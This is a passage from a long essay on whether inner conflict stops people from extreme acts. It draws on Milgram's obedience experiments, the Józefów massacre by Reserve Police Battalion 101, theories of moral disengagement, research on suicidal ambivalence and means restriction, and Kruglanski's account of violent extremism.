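The teacher then tested the learner on pairs of words. Each time the learner made a mistake, the teacher had to press the next switch on a shock generator. Its 30 switches ran from 15 to 450 volts, with labels from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock" and finally "XXX". The learner received no shocks, but at 300 volts he pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts and then fell silent. If the teacher wanted to stop, the experimenter asked him to continue, using up to four standard replies. In the last, the experimenter falsely said that the teacher had no other choice, though he could not punish a teacher who walked out.

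Fourteen psychology students had predicted that about one person in a hundred would go to 450 volts, but 26 of the 40 men did.

Many of the men sweated, trembled, groaned and dug their fingernails into their flesh. Fourteen had fits of nervous laughter, one so violent that the experimenter had to stop the session. A businessman who had arrived smiling was stuttering and twitching within 20 minutes. He pushed his fist into his forehead and muttered that they should stop, but he obeyed to the end. Some obedient men stayed calm, while others voiced the same fears as the men who refused.

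Nobody refused before the learner began pounding. Five men stopped after the 300-volt shock, and nine more stopped between 315 and 375 volts. The other 26 gave the 390-volt shock and all four after it. The men who acted on their objections did so soon after the learner protested. By 390 volts, the most reluctant men had left and the learner had gone silent, so the rest had nothing new to react to.

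### How the obedience rate changed

Milgram later ran many variations of the experiment. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) pooled 21 of them in *Meta-Milgram* and found that 43.6 per cent of the 740 participants went to 450 volts. The rate for each variation depended heavily on the circumstances.

| Variation | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Another person presses the switch while the participant reads the words | 37 of 40 (93%) |
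| The learner pounds on the wall but doesn't cry out | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| The learner cries out from the next room | 25 of 40 (63%) |
| The learner sits in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| The participant holds the learner's hand to a shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| The experimenter leaves and can only be telephoned | 9 of 40 (23%) |
| Two experimenters disagree about continuing | 4 of 20 (20%) |
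| The learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| The participant chooses the level of shock | 1 of 40 (3%) |

The last row shows that hardly anyone wanted to give severe shocks for their own sake. The motive came from the experimenter and conflicted with the participants' own reluctance. In another variation, when the learner urged the teacher to continue and the experimenter told him to stop, all 20 participants stopped.

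These results look more like people weighing the experimenter's orders against the victim's suffering than like an inner veto on hurting people. Obedience fell both when Milgram brought the victim closer and when he moved the experimenter away, and Haslam and colleagues found that the two sides of the conflict mattered about equally. If some participants had a veto and the rest had no objection, removing the experimenter should have made little difference. But Milgram designed the variations one at a time, with only 20 or 40 people in each, and tape recordings show that the experimenter often went beyond his four standard replies.

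In 2008 the psychologist Dominic Packer combined data from eight variations of Milgram's experiment to see when people refused. They were most likely to stop at 150 volts, when the learner first demanded to be let out, and his growing cries of pain after that had no clear effect. Packer concluded that those who refused were responding to the learner's right to leave more than to his suffering. One of Milgram's variations makes that less certain, because 16 of 40 participants went to the end even though the learner had agreed to take part only if he could leave when he wanted.

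### Why distress did not stop them

In 1963 Milgram attributed the conflict to two deeply ingrained dispositions, one against harming people and the other towards obeying legitimate authorities. He also listed features of the experiment that favoured obedience. It took place at Yale, which had a fine reputation, the learner had volunteered, the experimenter had said that the shocks caused no lasting damage, and the participants had only minutes to think.

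His book *Obedience to Authority* (1974) added the "agentic state", in which a person sees himself as an instrument of somebody else's wishes and stops feeling responsible for what he does. Milgram also gave a rule for when obedience ends. A person obeys as long as

B > s − r

where B is the strength of whatever binds him to the authority, s is the strain he feels and r is the amount by which he manages to relieve it. Suppose a man's obligation to the experimenter has a strength of 10 and his strain is 14. He should refuse, unless he can relieve more than 4 of it by looking away, pressing the switch as briefly as possible or complaining. Milgram thought that complaining let a man feel he was on the right side without having to break with the experimenter. If so, a protest can help someone continue. The rule can't predict who will refuse, however, because nobody has an independent measure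 of r.

Jerry Burger's partial replication, *Replicating Milgram* (2009), offers some evidence about protest. Burger stopped everyone at 150 volts for ethical reasons, knowing that 79 per cent of Milgram's participants who went past that point had continued to the end. In his basic version, 70 per cent of 40 people were ready to go on, compared with 82.5 per cent in Milgram's. If 79 per cent of them had then gone to 450 volts, the final rate would have been about 55 per cent. A replication by Dariusz Doliński and colleagues in 2015 found more obedience than Milgram had, though with lower shocks, according to Behavioral Scientist's *How Would People Behave in Milgram's Experiment Today?*

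Burger measured his participants' empathy with a questionnaire before the experiment. Those who scored high on concern for others voiced reluctance earlier than the rest, but they were no more likely to refuse. Only 12 people refused in the basic version, and Burger had screened out anyone he thought the procedure might upset too much, so he could have missed a modest effect. Still, distinguishing distress from restraint requires this comparison, and empathy seems to have affected when people objected more than whether they stopped.

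Götz, Mitschke and Eder (2023), in *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority*, tested the agentic state more directly. They asked people to drop live beetles into an electric coffee grinder and switch it on. A hidden compartment saved the beetles, but no participant in the second experiment voiced suspicion of the machine. The experimenter told half the participants to do it and reminded the other half that the decision was theirs. In the first experiment, 96 per cent obeyed the plain instruction and 32 per cent complied after the reminder. In the second, the figures were 71 and 37 per cent. Most people in both groups were willing to grind beetles that were already dead, so disgust at the mess can't explain the difference.

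People who thought they had killed the beetles felt worse than they had after grinding coffee beans. They also rated themselves more responsible for the beetles than for the beans, which is the opposite of what agentic state theory predicts. Götz and colleagues thought that most of the obedient people in their video recordings seemed to feel obliged to do their part in a task they had agreed to do with somebody else. Killing a beetle is very different from harming a person, but the experiment shows people obeying against their own wishes without shifting the blame to someone else.

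*Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity* (Haslam and Reicher, 2012) offers a rival explanation called engaged followership, in which people help authorities they identify with, who present vicious acts as virtuous. On this account, Milgram's participants would have continued because they believed in science. This could explain the calm participants better than it explains the businessman with his fist against his forehead.

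### Did they believe in the shocks?

All of this assumes that participants thought they were hurting someone. In 1963 Milgram reported that almost all of them did, and that on average they rated the pain of the last shocks 13.4 out of 14.

The psychologist and writer Gina Perry searched Milgram's archive and found reasons to doubt his conclusions. In *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2019) reanalysed an unpublished study by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata. In 18 of 23 variations of the experiment, participants who fully believed the shocks were real gave weaker shocks on average than those who had doubts. PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019) describes an earlier analysis of 91 conversations recorded straight after the sessions. Most obedient participants said they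 had continued because they thought the learner wasn't really being harmed.

Milgram sent his participants a questionnaire after the experiments and published the replies in his 1974 book. About 56 per cent said they had fully believed in the shocks, including 62.5 per cent of those who had refused to go on and 48 per cent of those who had obeyed. Those figures imply that 38 per cent of the full believers had gone to 450 volts, compared with 52 per cent of everyone else. People who believed the harm was real were therefore more likely to refuse, which supports the claim that inner conflict restrains people, but more than a third of them still went to the end. The true gap may also be smaller, because participants who had gone to 450 volts had a strong reason to decide afterwards that they had never quite believed in the shocks.

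In 1972, Charles Sheridan and Richard King had 26 students give real shocks to a puppy they could see, to remove doubt about whether participants believed the shocks were real. Twenty went to the highest level, including all 13 women, some of whom were crying.

### The policemen at Józefów

Milgram's participants killed nobody. The men of Reserve Police Battalion 101 killed thousands of people after their commander had told them they could refuse.

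The battalion was a German unit of about 500 men, most of them middle-aged and from Hamburg. The American historian Christopher Browning reconstructed its actions in occupied Poland for his book *Ordinary Men* (1992), using statements former members gave to prosecutors in the 1960s and early 1970s. He says in a Yad Vashem interview, *Prof. Christopher Browning*, that the men were neither disturbed nor highly ideological, and that the police had selected most of them fairly randomly.

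On the morning of 13 July 1942, outside the village of Józefów, Major Wilhelm Trapp, pale and with tears in his eyes, told his battalion to round up the village's Jews, set aside the men who could work, and shoot the women, children and old people. He then said that any of the older men who didn't feel up to it could step out. One man did, and his captain began to berate him. Trapp silenced the captain, and ten or twelve others then came forward. Fewer than 3 per cent of the battalion accepted the offer.

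In the forest, each shooter walked beside the person he was about to kill, made them lie face down and fired into the back of the neck at close range. Some men asked their officers to release them after one or two killings, and others hid in the village or deliberately missed. Browning estimates that 10 to 20 per cent of those assigned to shoot got out of it in these ways. The rest continued until they had killed about 1,500 people. That evening the men ate little and drank heavily, and hardly anyone wanted to talk about what had happened. Although witnesses had seen Trapp weeping during the day and asking why he had received such orders, he excused only individual men and did not call off the massacre.

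Browning gives several reasons why so few men stepped out. Trapp gave them the choice without warning, so they had no time to think. They would have had to break ranks in front of men they lived with, and leave those men to do a horrible job without them. Those who did refuse usually said they were too weak to kill, which avoided accusing anyone else of doing wrong. Huck Finn also saw his refusal to betray Jim as weakness.

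One metalworker from Bremerhaven shot only children. The man next to him was shooting the mothers, and the metalworker reasoned that the children couldn't live without them. His conscience troubled him, but this reasoning let him ease it while he killed.

The killing became easier for the policemen as the battalion's duties changed. In August, at Łomazy, auxiliaries recruited from Soviet prisoners of war did most of the shooting while the policemen rounded people up and guarded them. Nobody offered the policemen a choice that time, and Browning thinks they found it easier not to have one. After that they mostly cleared ghettos and forced people onto trains to the death camp at Treblinka, where others did the killing out of their sight. By the autumn, officers looking for men to hunt down Jews hiding in the forests usually had enough volunteers. Browning concludes that a core of eager killers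 had formed, while the largest group did whatever they were told without seeking opportunities to kill, and fewer than 20 per cent refused or avoided killing. The battalion eventually shot 38,000 Jews and deported 45,000 more, according to the introduction to Psychiatry Podcast's interview with Browning, *Ordinary Men Transcript*.

The men's revulsion was strongest on the first day, when few of them had killed before, and even then it stopped only a minority from shooting. Ainslie's theory would predict some of what followed, because a man who has shot people once has less reason to expect to refuse next time.

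### Were they reluctant at all?

The American political scientist Daniel Goldhagen thought Browning had misunderstood these men. He argued in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) that they killed Jews because they believed it was right. He defended this view that year at a symposium published as Goldhagen, Browning and Wieseltier's *The "Willing Executioners"/"Ordinary Men" Debate*. He said that no German was ever killed, jailed or seriously punished for refusing to kill Jews, and that officers in at least nine police battalions had told their men they didn't have to. One member of Battalion 101 recalled that so many men volunteered for firing squads that some had to stay behind.

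Goldhagen also described killings that obedience can't explain, because they broke orders. They happened on a death march from the camp at Helmbrechts in the last weeks of the war. One of Himmler's adjutants ordered the guards to stop killing Jews and to treat the prisoners well. Over the next three weeks the guards killed 275 of 580 Jewish women, but none of the roughly 600 non-Jewish women who had set out with them.

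If Goldhagen is right, the policemen are a poor test of whether conscience restrains people, because they approved of the killing. Their distress at Józefów might have been disgust at blood and bone, as a medical student can feel sick at his first operation without thinking surgery is wrong.

Browning agrees that years of propaganda had influenced the men, but doesn't think it had prepared them to kill or made them eager to. He points out that the battalion included some policemen from Luxembourg, who hadn't grown up in German political culture but seem to have behaved like the others. Ukrainians, Lithuanians and Latvians also killed Jews in large numbers, and Germans also killed Soviet prisoners and disabled people. So a hatred of Jews peculiar to Germany isn't needed to explain how men like these became killers, although the evidence about the Luxembourgers is thin.

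Both historians relied on statements by men who might face trial and so had good reason to exaggerate their reluctance and no reason to mention hating Jews. The statements make it likely that many of the men were upset at Józefów, but they can't show how many thought the killing was wrong. Goldhagen's best evidence about guards who killed without orders comes from other units, and his theory doesn't easily explain why Trapp wept. It better explains the men who eagerly volunteered in later months, unless they too had been reluctant at first and killing had changed them.

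### How people settle the conflict in favour of the act

The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term "moral disengagement" for the ways people keep their own moral standards from applying to what they do. They may say that the act serves a good cause, give it a harmless name or compare it with something worse. They may blame their orders, share the blame with a group or avoid learning what happened to the victim. They may also decide that the victim deserved it or is less than human. In the earlier example, moral disengagement brings the colonel's compassion close to zero rather than outweighing it.

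In 1975, Bandura and two colleagues had students supervise teams and choose how strong a shock to give them for bad decisions. Students who overheard an assistant call their team animalistic and rotten gave stronger shocks than those who overheard praise or a neutral description. Students also gave stronger shocks when they shared responsibility for the shock level.

In 2005 Bandura, Michael Osofsky and Philip Zimbardo surveyed 246 staff at American prisons that carried out executions. The executioners used moral disengagement the most, and the staff who supported the condemned prisoners and the victims' families used it the least. The survey can't show whether executioners learned to think this way on the job or had volunteered because they already did.

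Moral disengagement explains calm killers better than troubled ones, because a person who has fully disengaged should not feel troubled. It may be most useful for explaining how the policemen changed after Józefów.

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton thought that some killers kept their consciences by dividing themselves. For *The Nazi Doctors* (1986), he interviewed former Nazi doctors and prisoners who had worked under them. At Auschwitz, SS doctors stood on the railway ramp and chose which arrivals would go straight to the gas chambers. Lifton argued that such a doctor formed a second self, a process he called doubling. The second self could run the selections by the camp's standards, while the earlier self remained a humane physician and a loving father. Each was complete enough to act as the whole person, and the second took part in the killing so that the first could avoid guilt. Lifton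 insisted that the doctor was responsible for both selves.

New doctors often arrived horrified, then drank with colleagues and adjusted within weeks. According to a former colleague whom Lifton interviewed, a young doctor named Hans Delmotte broke down after a selection and asked to be sent to the front. His superiors assigned Josef Mengele to guide him. Mengele persuaded him that the work was necessary, and Delmotte then took part.

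In doubling, different motives govern a person's behavior at different times, so a doctor's kindness at home does not protect the prisoners he meets on the ramp at Auschwitz. It is harder to establish that he really had two selves. Lifton's subjects described their crimes some thirty years later, when they had strong reasons to portray the man on the ramp as somebody else. Most people also behave differently at work and at home without having a second self.

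In *Virtuous Violence* (2014), the anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai argue that most violence is morally motivated. They mean that the attacker feels he ought to do it to create, protect or restore the kind of social relationship that people in his culture consider right. A father who beats a disobedient son is enforcing his authority, and a man who kills his brother's murderer is avenging his brother. Such attackers may dread the act, but on this account they experience their dread as a temptation to neglect a duty, which is how Himmler described his men's feelings about the corpses.

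Fiske and Rai support their thesis with examples from many cultures, including war, blood feuds, initiation rites and honour killings. These examples show that moral motives are common, but not that they account for most violence. Attackers also tend to find moral reasons for their violence afterwards, and nearly any quarrel can count as an attempt to regulate a relationship.

In 2017 Rai, Piercarlo Valdesolo and Jesse Graham reported experiments that help distinguish this theory from Bandura's. Describing strangers in dehumanising language made people more willing to harm them for money, but no more willing to harm them as punishment for immoral behaviour. People may need to stop seeing others as human before hurting them for profit but not before punishing them, perhaps because a punisher wants the victim to understand what is happening and why. The participants only said what they would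 do in imagined situations.

### When distress led to refusal

Refusal was more common when people could get out without a confrontation. Haslam and colleagues report that only 9 of 40 participants went to the end after the experimenter had left the room. Some of the others told him by telephone that they were raising the shocks while they kept pressing the lowest switch. At Józefów, men could accept Trapp's offer to step out before the killing, but they had to do so in front of their whole company. The share of the battalion that accepted was smaller than the share of the shooters who slipped away once the killing had begun.

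Seeing others refuse also helps people disobey, though not always. Milgram's obedience rate fell to 10 per cent when two fellow teachers refused to go on, and Trapp's protection of the first man who stepped out encouraged ten or twelve more to do the same. But in Burger's study, 63 per cent of participants continued after seeing one person refuse, not significantly fewer than the 70 per cent who continued without seeing a refusal. Burger's dissenter stopped at 90 volts, before the learner had demanded to be let out, whereas Milgram's two stopped at 150 and 210. A refusal may have more influence if it comes when the participant already wants to stop, or if a second person joins in.

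Milgram's participants were less obedient when the learner was nearer or was someone they knew. Closeness also seems to have caused much of the revulsion at Józefów, where the shooters had walked into the forest beside their victims and several asked to be relieved after talking to them. Most of the men kept shooting, but the battalion's superiors noticed how badly they had taken it. From then on, the superiors gave most of the shooting to the auxiliaries and had the policemen load the trains.

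## Does ambivalence protect people who are considering suicide?

Suicide is the best-measured case of inner conflict over an irreversible act. Clinicians have asked thousands of patients how strongly they wanted to die and how strongly they wanted to live, and researchers have later checked death records to see which of them died by suicide. By contrast, nobody measured how reluctant the policemen at Józefów were before Major Trapp gave them their orders. Fear of punishment by others, which complicates the evidence on murder, also matters much less in suicide.

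Suicidal crises often pass, and help is effective. Anyone having suicidal thoughts can talk to a doctor, a crisis line or someone they trust, and should call the emergency services if they are in immediate danger.

Most people who consider suicide are ambivalent, meaning they have strong motives both for and against it. *Ambivalence model of suicidality* (Teismann, Britton and Forkmann, 2024) gives the example of someone who feels unable to bear their pain any longer but also wants to be there for their daughter. It cites a survey in which 94 per cent of suicidal people had at some time debated with themselves whether to live or die. Most people who think about suicide never attempt it. *The Role of Past Suicidal Behavior on Current Suicidality* cites a study of 84,850 adults in which 29 per cent of those who had suicidal thoughts went on to attempt it. As with murder, that figure alone doesn't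 show what stopped the others.

### Weighing the wish to die against the wish to live

In 1977 Maria Kovacs and Aaron Beck separately measured the wish to live and the wish to die in patients hospitalized after a suicide attempt. Patients whose wish to die was stronger than their wish to live had been more intent on dying when they made the attempt. According to the internal-struggle hypothesis, which grew out of this work, the danger depends on the balance between the two wishes, not only on the wish to die.

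Researchers later turned the balance between the wish to live and the wish to die into an index. A clinician rates each wish as absent (0), weak (1) or moderate to strong (2), then subtracts the wish-to-live score from the wish-to-die score.

| | No wish to live | Weak wish to live | Moderate to strong wish to live |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wish to die | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Weak wish to die | 1 | 0 | −1 |
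| Moderate to strong wish to die | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A person with two strong wishes gets the same score as a person with neither, so the index measures which wish is stronger but not how intense the conflict is.

*The Internal Struggle* (Brown et al., 2005) tested whether the index predicts suicide. It followed 5,814 patients from a psychiatric clinic at the University of Pennsylvania for a median of 10 years, during which 44 died by suicide. Each extra point on the index was associated with about 2.4 times the risk. People with the top score, who had a moderate to strong wish to die and no wish to live, had about 6.5 times the risk of everyone else, though with so few deaths the true ratio could be from about 3 to 15. Fewer than 1 per cent of all the patients died by suicide, so a ratio of 6.5 implies that roughly 95 per cent of those with the top score did not.

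The index still predicted suicide after Brown and colleagues adjusted for earlier attempts, time in psychiatric hospital, depression and other known risks. It did not predict death from natural causes, so poor physical health is unlikely to explain the result.

Their figures also suggest that even a weak wish to live makes a difference. Patients who scored 1 or 2 had, as a group, only about 2.7 times the risk of those with lower scores, so those who scored 1 must have had a much lower risk than those who scored 2. Someone with a strong wish to die scores 1 instead of 2 if they have a weak wish to live. But people with a weak wish to die and no wish to live also score 1, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a weak wish to live.

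Bryan, Rudd and colleagues (2016), in *The ebb and flow of the wish to live*, examined the wish to live and the wish to die separately in 152 soldiers who had recently attempted suicide or were thinking about it. Over two years, the soldiers who made an attempt had a weaker wish to live than the others, whichever of two treatments they received, but a stronger wish to die only if they received the usual treatment. This would be expected if the wish to live restrains people, although a weak wish to live might also be a sign of more severe illness.

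*Protective Factors Against Suicidal Acts in Major Depression* compared depressed patients who had attempted suicide with depressed patients who never had. Those who had never attempted suicide felt more responsible for their families and had more moral objections to suicide, although clinicians rated the two groups' depression as about equally severe. They also feared social disapproval more, which depends partly on other people. But the researchers asked about these motives after the attempts, and an attempt may change how people feel about their families and their lives.

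### Is ambivalence a protection or a warning?

Ambivalent people are safer than people who only want to die, but they are in more danger than people who have no wish to die. Ambivalence can therefore look harmful or protective depending on which groups a study compares. *The Internal Suicide Debate Hypothesis*, by Harris and McLean, reports an online survey with 1,016 responses in which people who debated suicide with themselves more often were more suicidal. This is unsurprising because people with no wish to die have no reason to debate suicide.

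In newer studies, researchers ask the same people about their wishes repeatedly to see which changes come first. Oakey-Frost, Moscardini and colleagues (2023), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Wish to Live, Wish to Die*, followed 49 students with a history of suicidal thoughts for ten days. A student's wish to die, but not their wish to live, predicted how much they would want to attempt suicide at the next rating, even after the researchers allowed for how much they already wanted to. *Dynamic association between suicidal ambivalence and suicide risk* (2024) describes similar results from 1,776 daily ratings by 16 former psychiatric inpatients who had attempted suicide. Their wish to die and their ambivalence each predicted how their own sense of risk would change by the next day.

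These results seem to conflict with the study of soldiers, in which the wish to live mattered more. But the students and former inpatients rated their desire or their risk, whereas Bryan and colleagues counted attempts. A wish to live could stop a person from acting on a desire for suicide without weakening that desire. Oakey-Frost and colleagues suggest that the wish to live may be closer to a stable trait, in which case ten days would be too short to show much of its effect. Both studies are too small to settle the question. In *Suicidal ambivalence*, a review of 28 articles, Teismann, Siebert and Forkmann (2024) found no agreed definition or measure of ambivalence, which makes such comparisons harder.

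The conflict can also do harm. Teismann and colleagues note that going back and forth is exhausting and may lead to more brooding, agitation and loss of sleep, which can make suicidal thoughts worse. They therefore want therapists to help patients settle the debate in favour of living, or step out of it, instead of relying on it to keep them safe. In Schwartz's terms, firefighters would be most active in people worn down in this way.

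### How quickly people act

A wish to live has little time to restrain someone who acts within minutes of deciding. Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues (2009), in *The Duration of the Suicidal Process*, interviewed 82 patients at an Austrian hospital within three days of a suicide attempt. Nearly half said the attempt came within ten minutes of their first thought of suicide in that crisis, and 74 per cent said it came within ten minutes of their decision.

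Other studies found somewhat longer intervals. Harvard's Means Matter page *When?* cites a 2001 study of people who had nearly died, in which 24 per cent reported less than five minutes between decision and attempt, and another 47 per cent reported an hour or less. *Duration of suicide process among suicide attempters*, by Kattimani, Sarkar and colleagues, found that the whole process took a median of 30 minutes among people in India who had attempted suicide, and more than two hours for about a quarter of them. ScienceAlert reports a study in which most patients gave an interval of either less than five minutes or more than three hours, so an average may not describe either group well.

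The opposing motive can persist even when the interval is short. The Austrian patients most often said they spent the time reflecting on their lives or thinking of their partner or family. Teismann and colleagues cite a study in which half of those who attempted suicide were still ambivalent during the attempt. Interviews with survivors suggest that some people push their ambivalence aside without resolving it and think of little but death. In Sotala's terms, reasons to live would then hardly enter the shared workspace, even if they had been strong the day before.

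A ringing phone or a stranger speaking to the person can be enough to break that preoccupation, and they may then remember why they wanted to live. Most of the Austrian patients had some contact with another person during the crisis, usually by telephone. Sixteen told someone that they wanted to die, and 25 felt they had at least hinted at it. Deisenhammer and colleagues therefore recommend teaching the public to recognise the signs and to err on the side of asking.

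The intervals show how fast people acted, not how long the wish to die would have lasted if they had waited. Repeated ratings are better evidence of how long it lasts. *The Use of Mobile Assessments for Monitoring Mental Health in Youth* summarises a review which found that suicidal thoughts often rise or fall sharply within a few hours.

### What happens to people who survive

Few people who survive a suicide attempt later die by suicide, which suggests that the wish to die usually doesn't last. *The Role of Past Suicidal Behavior on Current Suicidality* reports that 1.6 per cent die by suicide within a year. In 2002 David Owens and colleagues combined studies of people who had gone to hospital after harming themselves, and found that about 7 per cent had died by suicide after more than nine years. That is still far above the rate in the general population, so people need care after an attempt.

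Survivors' feelings are more mixed than these figures might suggest. In the studies that Teismann and colleagues cite, about 35 per cent were glad to have survived, 36 to 43 per cent were ambivalent and 14 to 22 per cent regretted surviving. Most therefore had at least some wish to live soon after the attempt. Those who wished they had died were about two and a half times as likely to die by suicide eventually as those who were glad or ambivalent.

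People who survive a suicide attempt may differ from those who die, and we can't ask the dead whether they wished to live. The American researcher Richard Seiden partly avoided this problem in 1978 by tracing 515 people whom others had stopped before they could make an attempt. About 94 per cent were still alive or had died of natural causes. People who were already hesitating may have been easier to stop, so the figure might be lower for those who were more determined.

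### When a lethal means becomes harder to obtain

Evidence from changes that affect a whole population doesn't depend on anyone's memory. In the 1960s and early 1970s, a change unrelated to suicide prevention gradually removed a lethal means from most British homes. The criminologists Ronald Clarke and Pat Mayhew reported in 1988 that this means had accounted for more than 40 per cent of suicides in England and Wales in 1963, but almost none by 1975. Over the same years, total annual suicides fell by 35 per cent, from 5,714 to 3,693, while suicide was increasing in most other European countries.

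If everyone who lost access had switched to another method, the total number of suicides would not have fallen. Other changes, such as better medical care, may have contributed, but they don't easily explain why Britain differed from its neighbours. In 2007 David Gunnell and colleagues reported a similar result from Sri Lanka, which had about 19,800 fewer suicides in the ten years after it began restricting the most dangerous forms of a common means than in the ten years before. There was no matching fall in hospital admissions after self-harm, so many people were probably still attempting suicide but surviving.

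Lack of means and inner restraint are rival explanations of why extreme acts are rare, but in suicide each seems to depend on the other. Lack of means prevents an attempt during the minutes or hours when the wish to live is too weak or too far from the person's mind to prevent it. It saves lives in the long run only because most people don't keep looking for another way once the crisis has passed. So a wish to live protects people best when an outside obstacle gives it time to return. This fits the earlier point that opposing motives are better at stopping long projects than momentary acts.

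### Planned deaths

Some people plan their deaths over a long period, and a delay of a few hours may protect them less. *Etiopathogenesis of Suicide* maintains that people who die by suicide have usually thought about it for weeks, months or years, and that impulsive attempts are less often fatal. In the Austrian study, patients who took more than ten minutes to go from thinking of suicide to attempting it were also more intent on dying. Research on survivors may therefore overstate how sudden most fatal crises are.

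Survivors may also misremember, or describe an attempt as more sudden or less serious than it was because they feel ashamed. Their accounts depend on when they consider the process to have begun. Two-thirds of the Austrian patients had attempted suicide before, so a process that took ten minutes on the day may have had a history of many years.

When someone considers suicide over a long period, their other motives have more time to prevail, and other people have more time to notice. *The forever decision* (2024), a study based on interviews with people who had survived a suicide attempt, found that some had begun preparing years earlier. It also found that people around them had rarely talked openly about the wish to die, and concluded that there is ample opportunity to help.

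### How treatment strengthens the wish to live

Therapists can prepare patients for a time when their reasons to live may be hard to remember. In a safety plan, a patient lists in advance what helps and whom to contact, and some patients fill a "hope box" with reminders of what they live for. Like Schelling's diners, who ordered lunch before they were hungry, these patients make a choice while they are calm to help themselves later.

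David Rudd and colleagues reported in 2015 that soldiers who received a brief cognitive behavioural therapy were about 60 per cent less likely to attempt suicide over two years than those who received the usual treatment. Bryan and colleagues, who used data from the same trial, found that among soldiers who had this therapy and made no attempt, the wish to live seemed to make the wish to die less stable. That may be part of how the therapy works, although the finding comes from the soldiers' own ratings.

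In another trial with suicidal soldiers, Jobes, Comtois and colleagues (2017) compared a treatment designed for suicidal patients with enhanced usual care. Soldiers improved with both, and those who had the specialised treatment were less likely to have any suicidal thoughts by three months. The trial had no untreated group, so we can't tell how much they would have improved anyway. Starting early may help too. In *The Influence of Treatment Latency on Suicide-Specific Treatment Outcomes*, Probert-Lindström, Bötschi and Gysin-Maillart say that a short therapy for people who have attempted suicide is effective, and cite evidence that patients respond less well the longer they wait to start treatment.

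## Do extremists lack competing motives?

Arie Kruglanski, a psychologist who studies terrorism, developed the theory closest to the idea that inner conflict prevents extreme acts. *To the Fringe and Back* (Kruglanski, Jasko and colleagues, 2017) argues that most people behave moderately because they have several basic needs and tend to avoid anything that satisfies one need while undermining another. A soldier may want the admiration he would win by charging an enemy position, but he also wants to live, so he stays where he is.

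The theorists call this motivational balance. In motivational imbalance, one need dominates, so the person considers acts he would normally rule out. A starving man may steal food or eat something disgusting. *The Call of the Wild*, a later article on the theory, gives the same explanation for violent extremists, extreme athletes and people who devote their lives to helping others.

On this account, extremists still have competing motives, but their dominant need suppresses them. For the colonel who considered firing on a crowd, shooting scored 10 for ambition, −8 for compassion and −3 for fear, a total of −1, while running for parliament scored 5 in total. If his ambition to seize power rises to 13, shooting scores 2. If instead his compassion weakens to −4, shooting scores 3. Either change alone leaves shooting below parliament. But if the rise in ambition also weakens his compassion to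 −4, shooting scores 6 and he gives the order.

*Violent Radicalism and the Psychology of Prepossession* (Kruglanski, 2018) draws on other psychologists' lists of basic needs, which include food, rest, safety, love, esteem, autonomy and competence, but not reluctance to hurt others. A balanced person would therefore hold back from violence mainly when it threatened something they needed themselves, such as their safety or their marriage. This account explains why few people become suicide bombers better than it explains why few people kill a relative for an inheritance when they could get away with it. Kruglanski and his colleagues count concern for victims as a restraint, but they discuss it mostly as something an ideology can remove.

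### Why imbalance should be rare

Kruglanski thinks few people can stay imbalanced for long because their neglected needs keep coming back to mind. Someone absorbed in his work may forget for an hour or two that he is hungry, but the pangs get worse until he notices them. To keep ignoring a basic need, he has to push it out of his mind, which takes effort. Extremism should therefore be stressful, and the more extreme it is, the fewer people should be able to keep it up.

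As an analogy, Kruglanski cites laboratory tasks in which people have to ignore a distraction. In the Stroop test, people take longer to name the ink colour when the word "green" is printed in blue. But a short delay in naming a colour doesn't show that suppressing a longing for one's family for years is exhausting.

Kruglanski and colleagues also cite the Norwegian researcher Tore Bjørgo's finding that people stay in militant far-right groups for about ten years on average. They offer this as evidence that extremism is relatively short-lived, but someone can do a great deal of harm in ten years. Membership is also a poor measure of imbalance, since a member may have a steady job and raise children.

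Imbalance is usually much briefer in animals. Experimenters can make a male mouse attack by stimulating certain brain cells, but they need much stronger stimulation while he is mating. After he ejaculates, stimulating the same cells readily triggers attacks again. Kruglanski thinks imbalance can last much longer in people because their beliefs and companions sustain it.

### Significance, narrative and network

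According to this theory, the dominant need in violent extremism is the quest for significance, which is the desire to matter and be respected. Humiliation or a chance of glory can arouse it. Kruglanski and colleagues give the example of Palestinian women who volunteered for suicide missions after suffering a stigma in their private lives, such as infertility or an alleged affair.

Most people who feel a need to matter turn to work, sport or art. Kruglanski and colleagues think that turning to violence also requires a narrative, a story in which someone is to blame for an injury and violence is the honourable response. The story may describe the enemy as vermin, which weakens concern for the victims. The person also needs a network of friends or relatives who accept the story and admire those who act on it. Researchers call this the 3N model, for need, narrative and network.

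Kruglanski and others found that suicide attackers whose lives showed more signs of a quest for significance had killed and wounded more people. Another study found that ideological extremists in the United States were more likely to have used violence if they had experienced abuse, rejection or failure. Both studies covered only people who had already become extremists, so they can't show how many humiliated people never became extremists.

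The quest for significance is also hard to disprove. Kruglanski treats revenge, devotion to a leader, hope of paradise and even payments to a bomber's family as ways of gaining significance. When he and two colleagues interviewed German neo-Nazis, fewer than half of the explanations the neo-Nazis gave for joining mentioned significance, while nearly 80 per cent mentioned the movement's ideology or its social support. He suggests that people may be unaware of their deeper motive, or may find it embarrassing. That could be true, but then extremists' failure to mention significance doesn't count against the theory. Fiske and Rai would say that in many of the same cases, people were doing what they considered their duty.

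The theorists also allow exceptions for the other two elements. Anders Breivik, who murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011, had no real network and put together his own justification. Kruglanski and colleagues reply that someone with enough confidence in his own judgment doesn't need other people to confirm it.

### How one goal suppresses others

Goal shielding is psychologists' term for the suppression of competing goals. In 2011, Catalina Köpetz and colleagues tested whether it makes people find more acts acceptable. They recruited students who cared equally about enjoying food and controlling their weight, strengthened the commitment to enjoyment in some of them, and asked everyone what they might have for lunch. According to Kruglanski, the students whose commitment to enjoyment was strengthened listed more foods than a comparison group, and the extra foods were tastier and more fattening.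 In a final experiment, the students listed more fattening foods because their dieting goal had become less active.

This is a small-scale version of what the theory predicts for violence. The students had dieting less in mind while they were choosing, though no one had argued against it. But they were only making lists, and most people object much more strongly to killing than to eating fattening food.

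### Obsessive and harmonious passion

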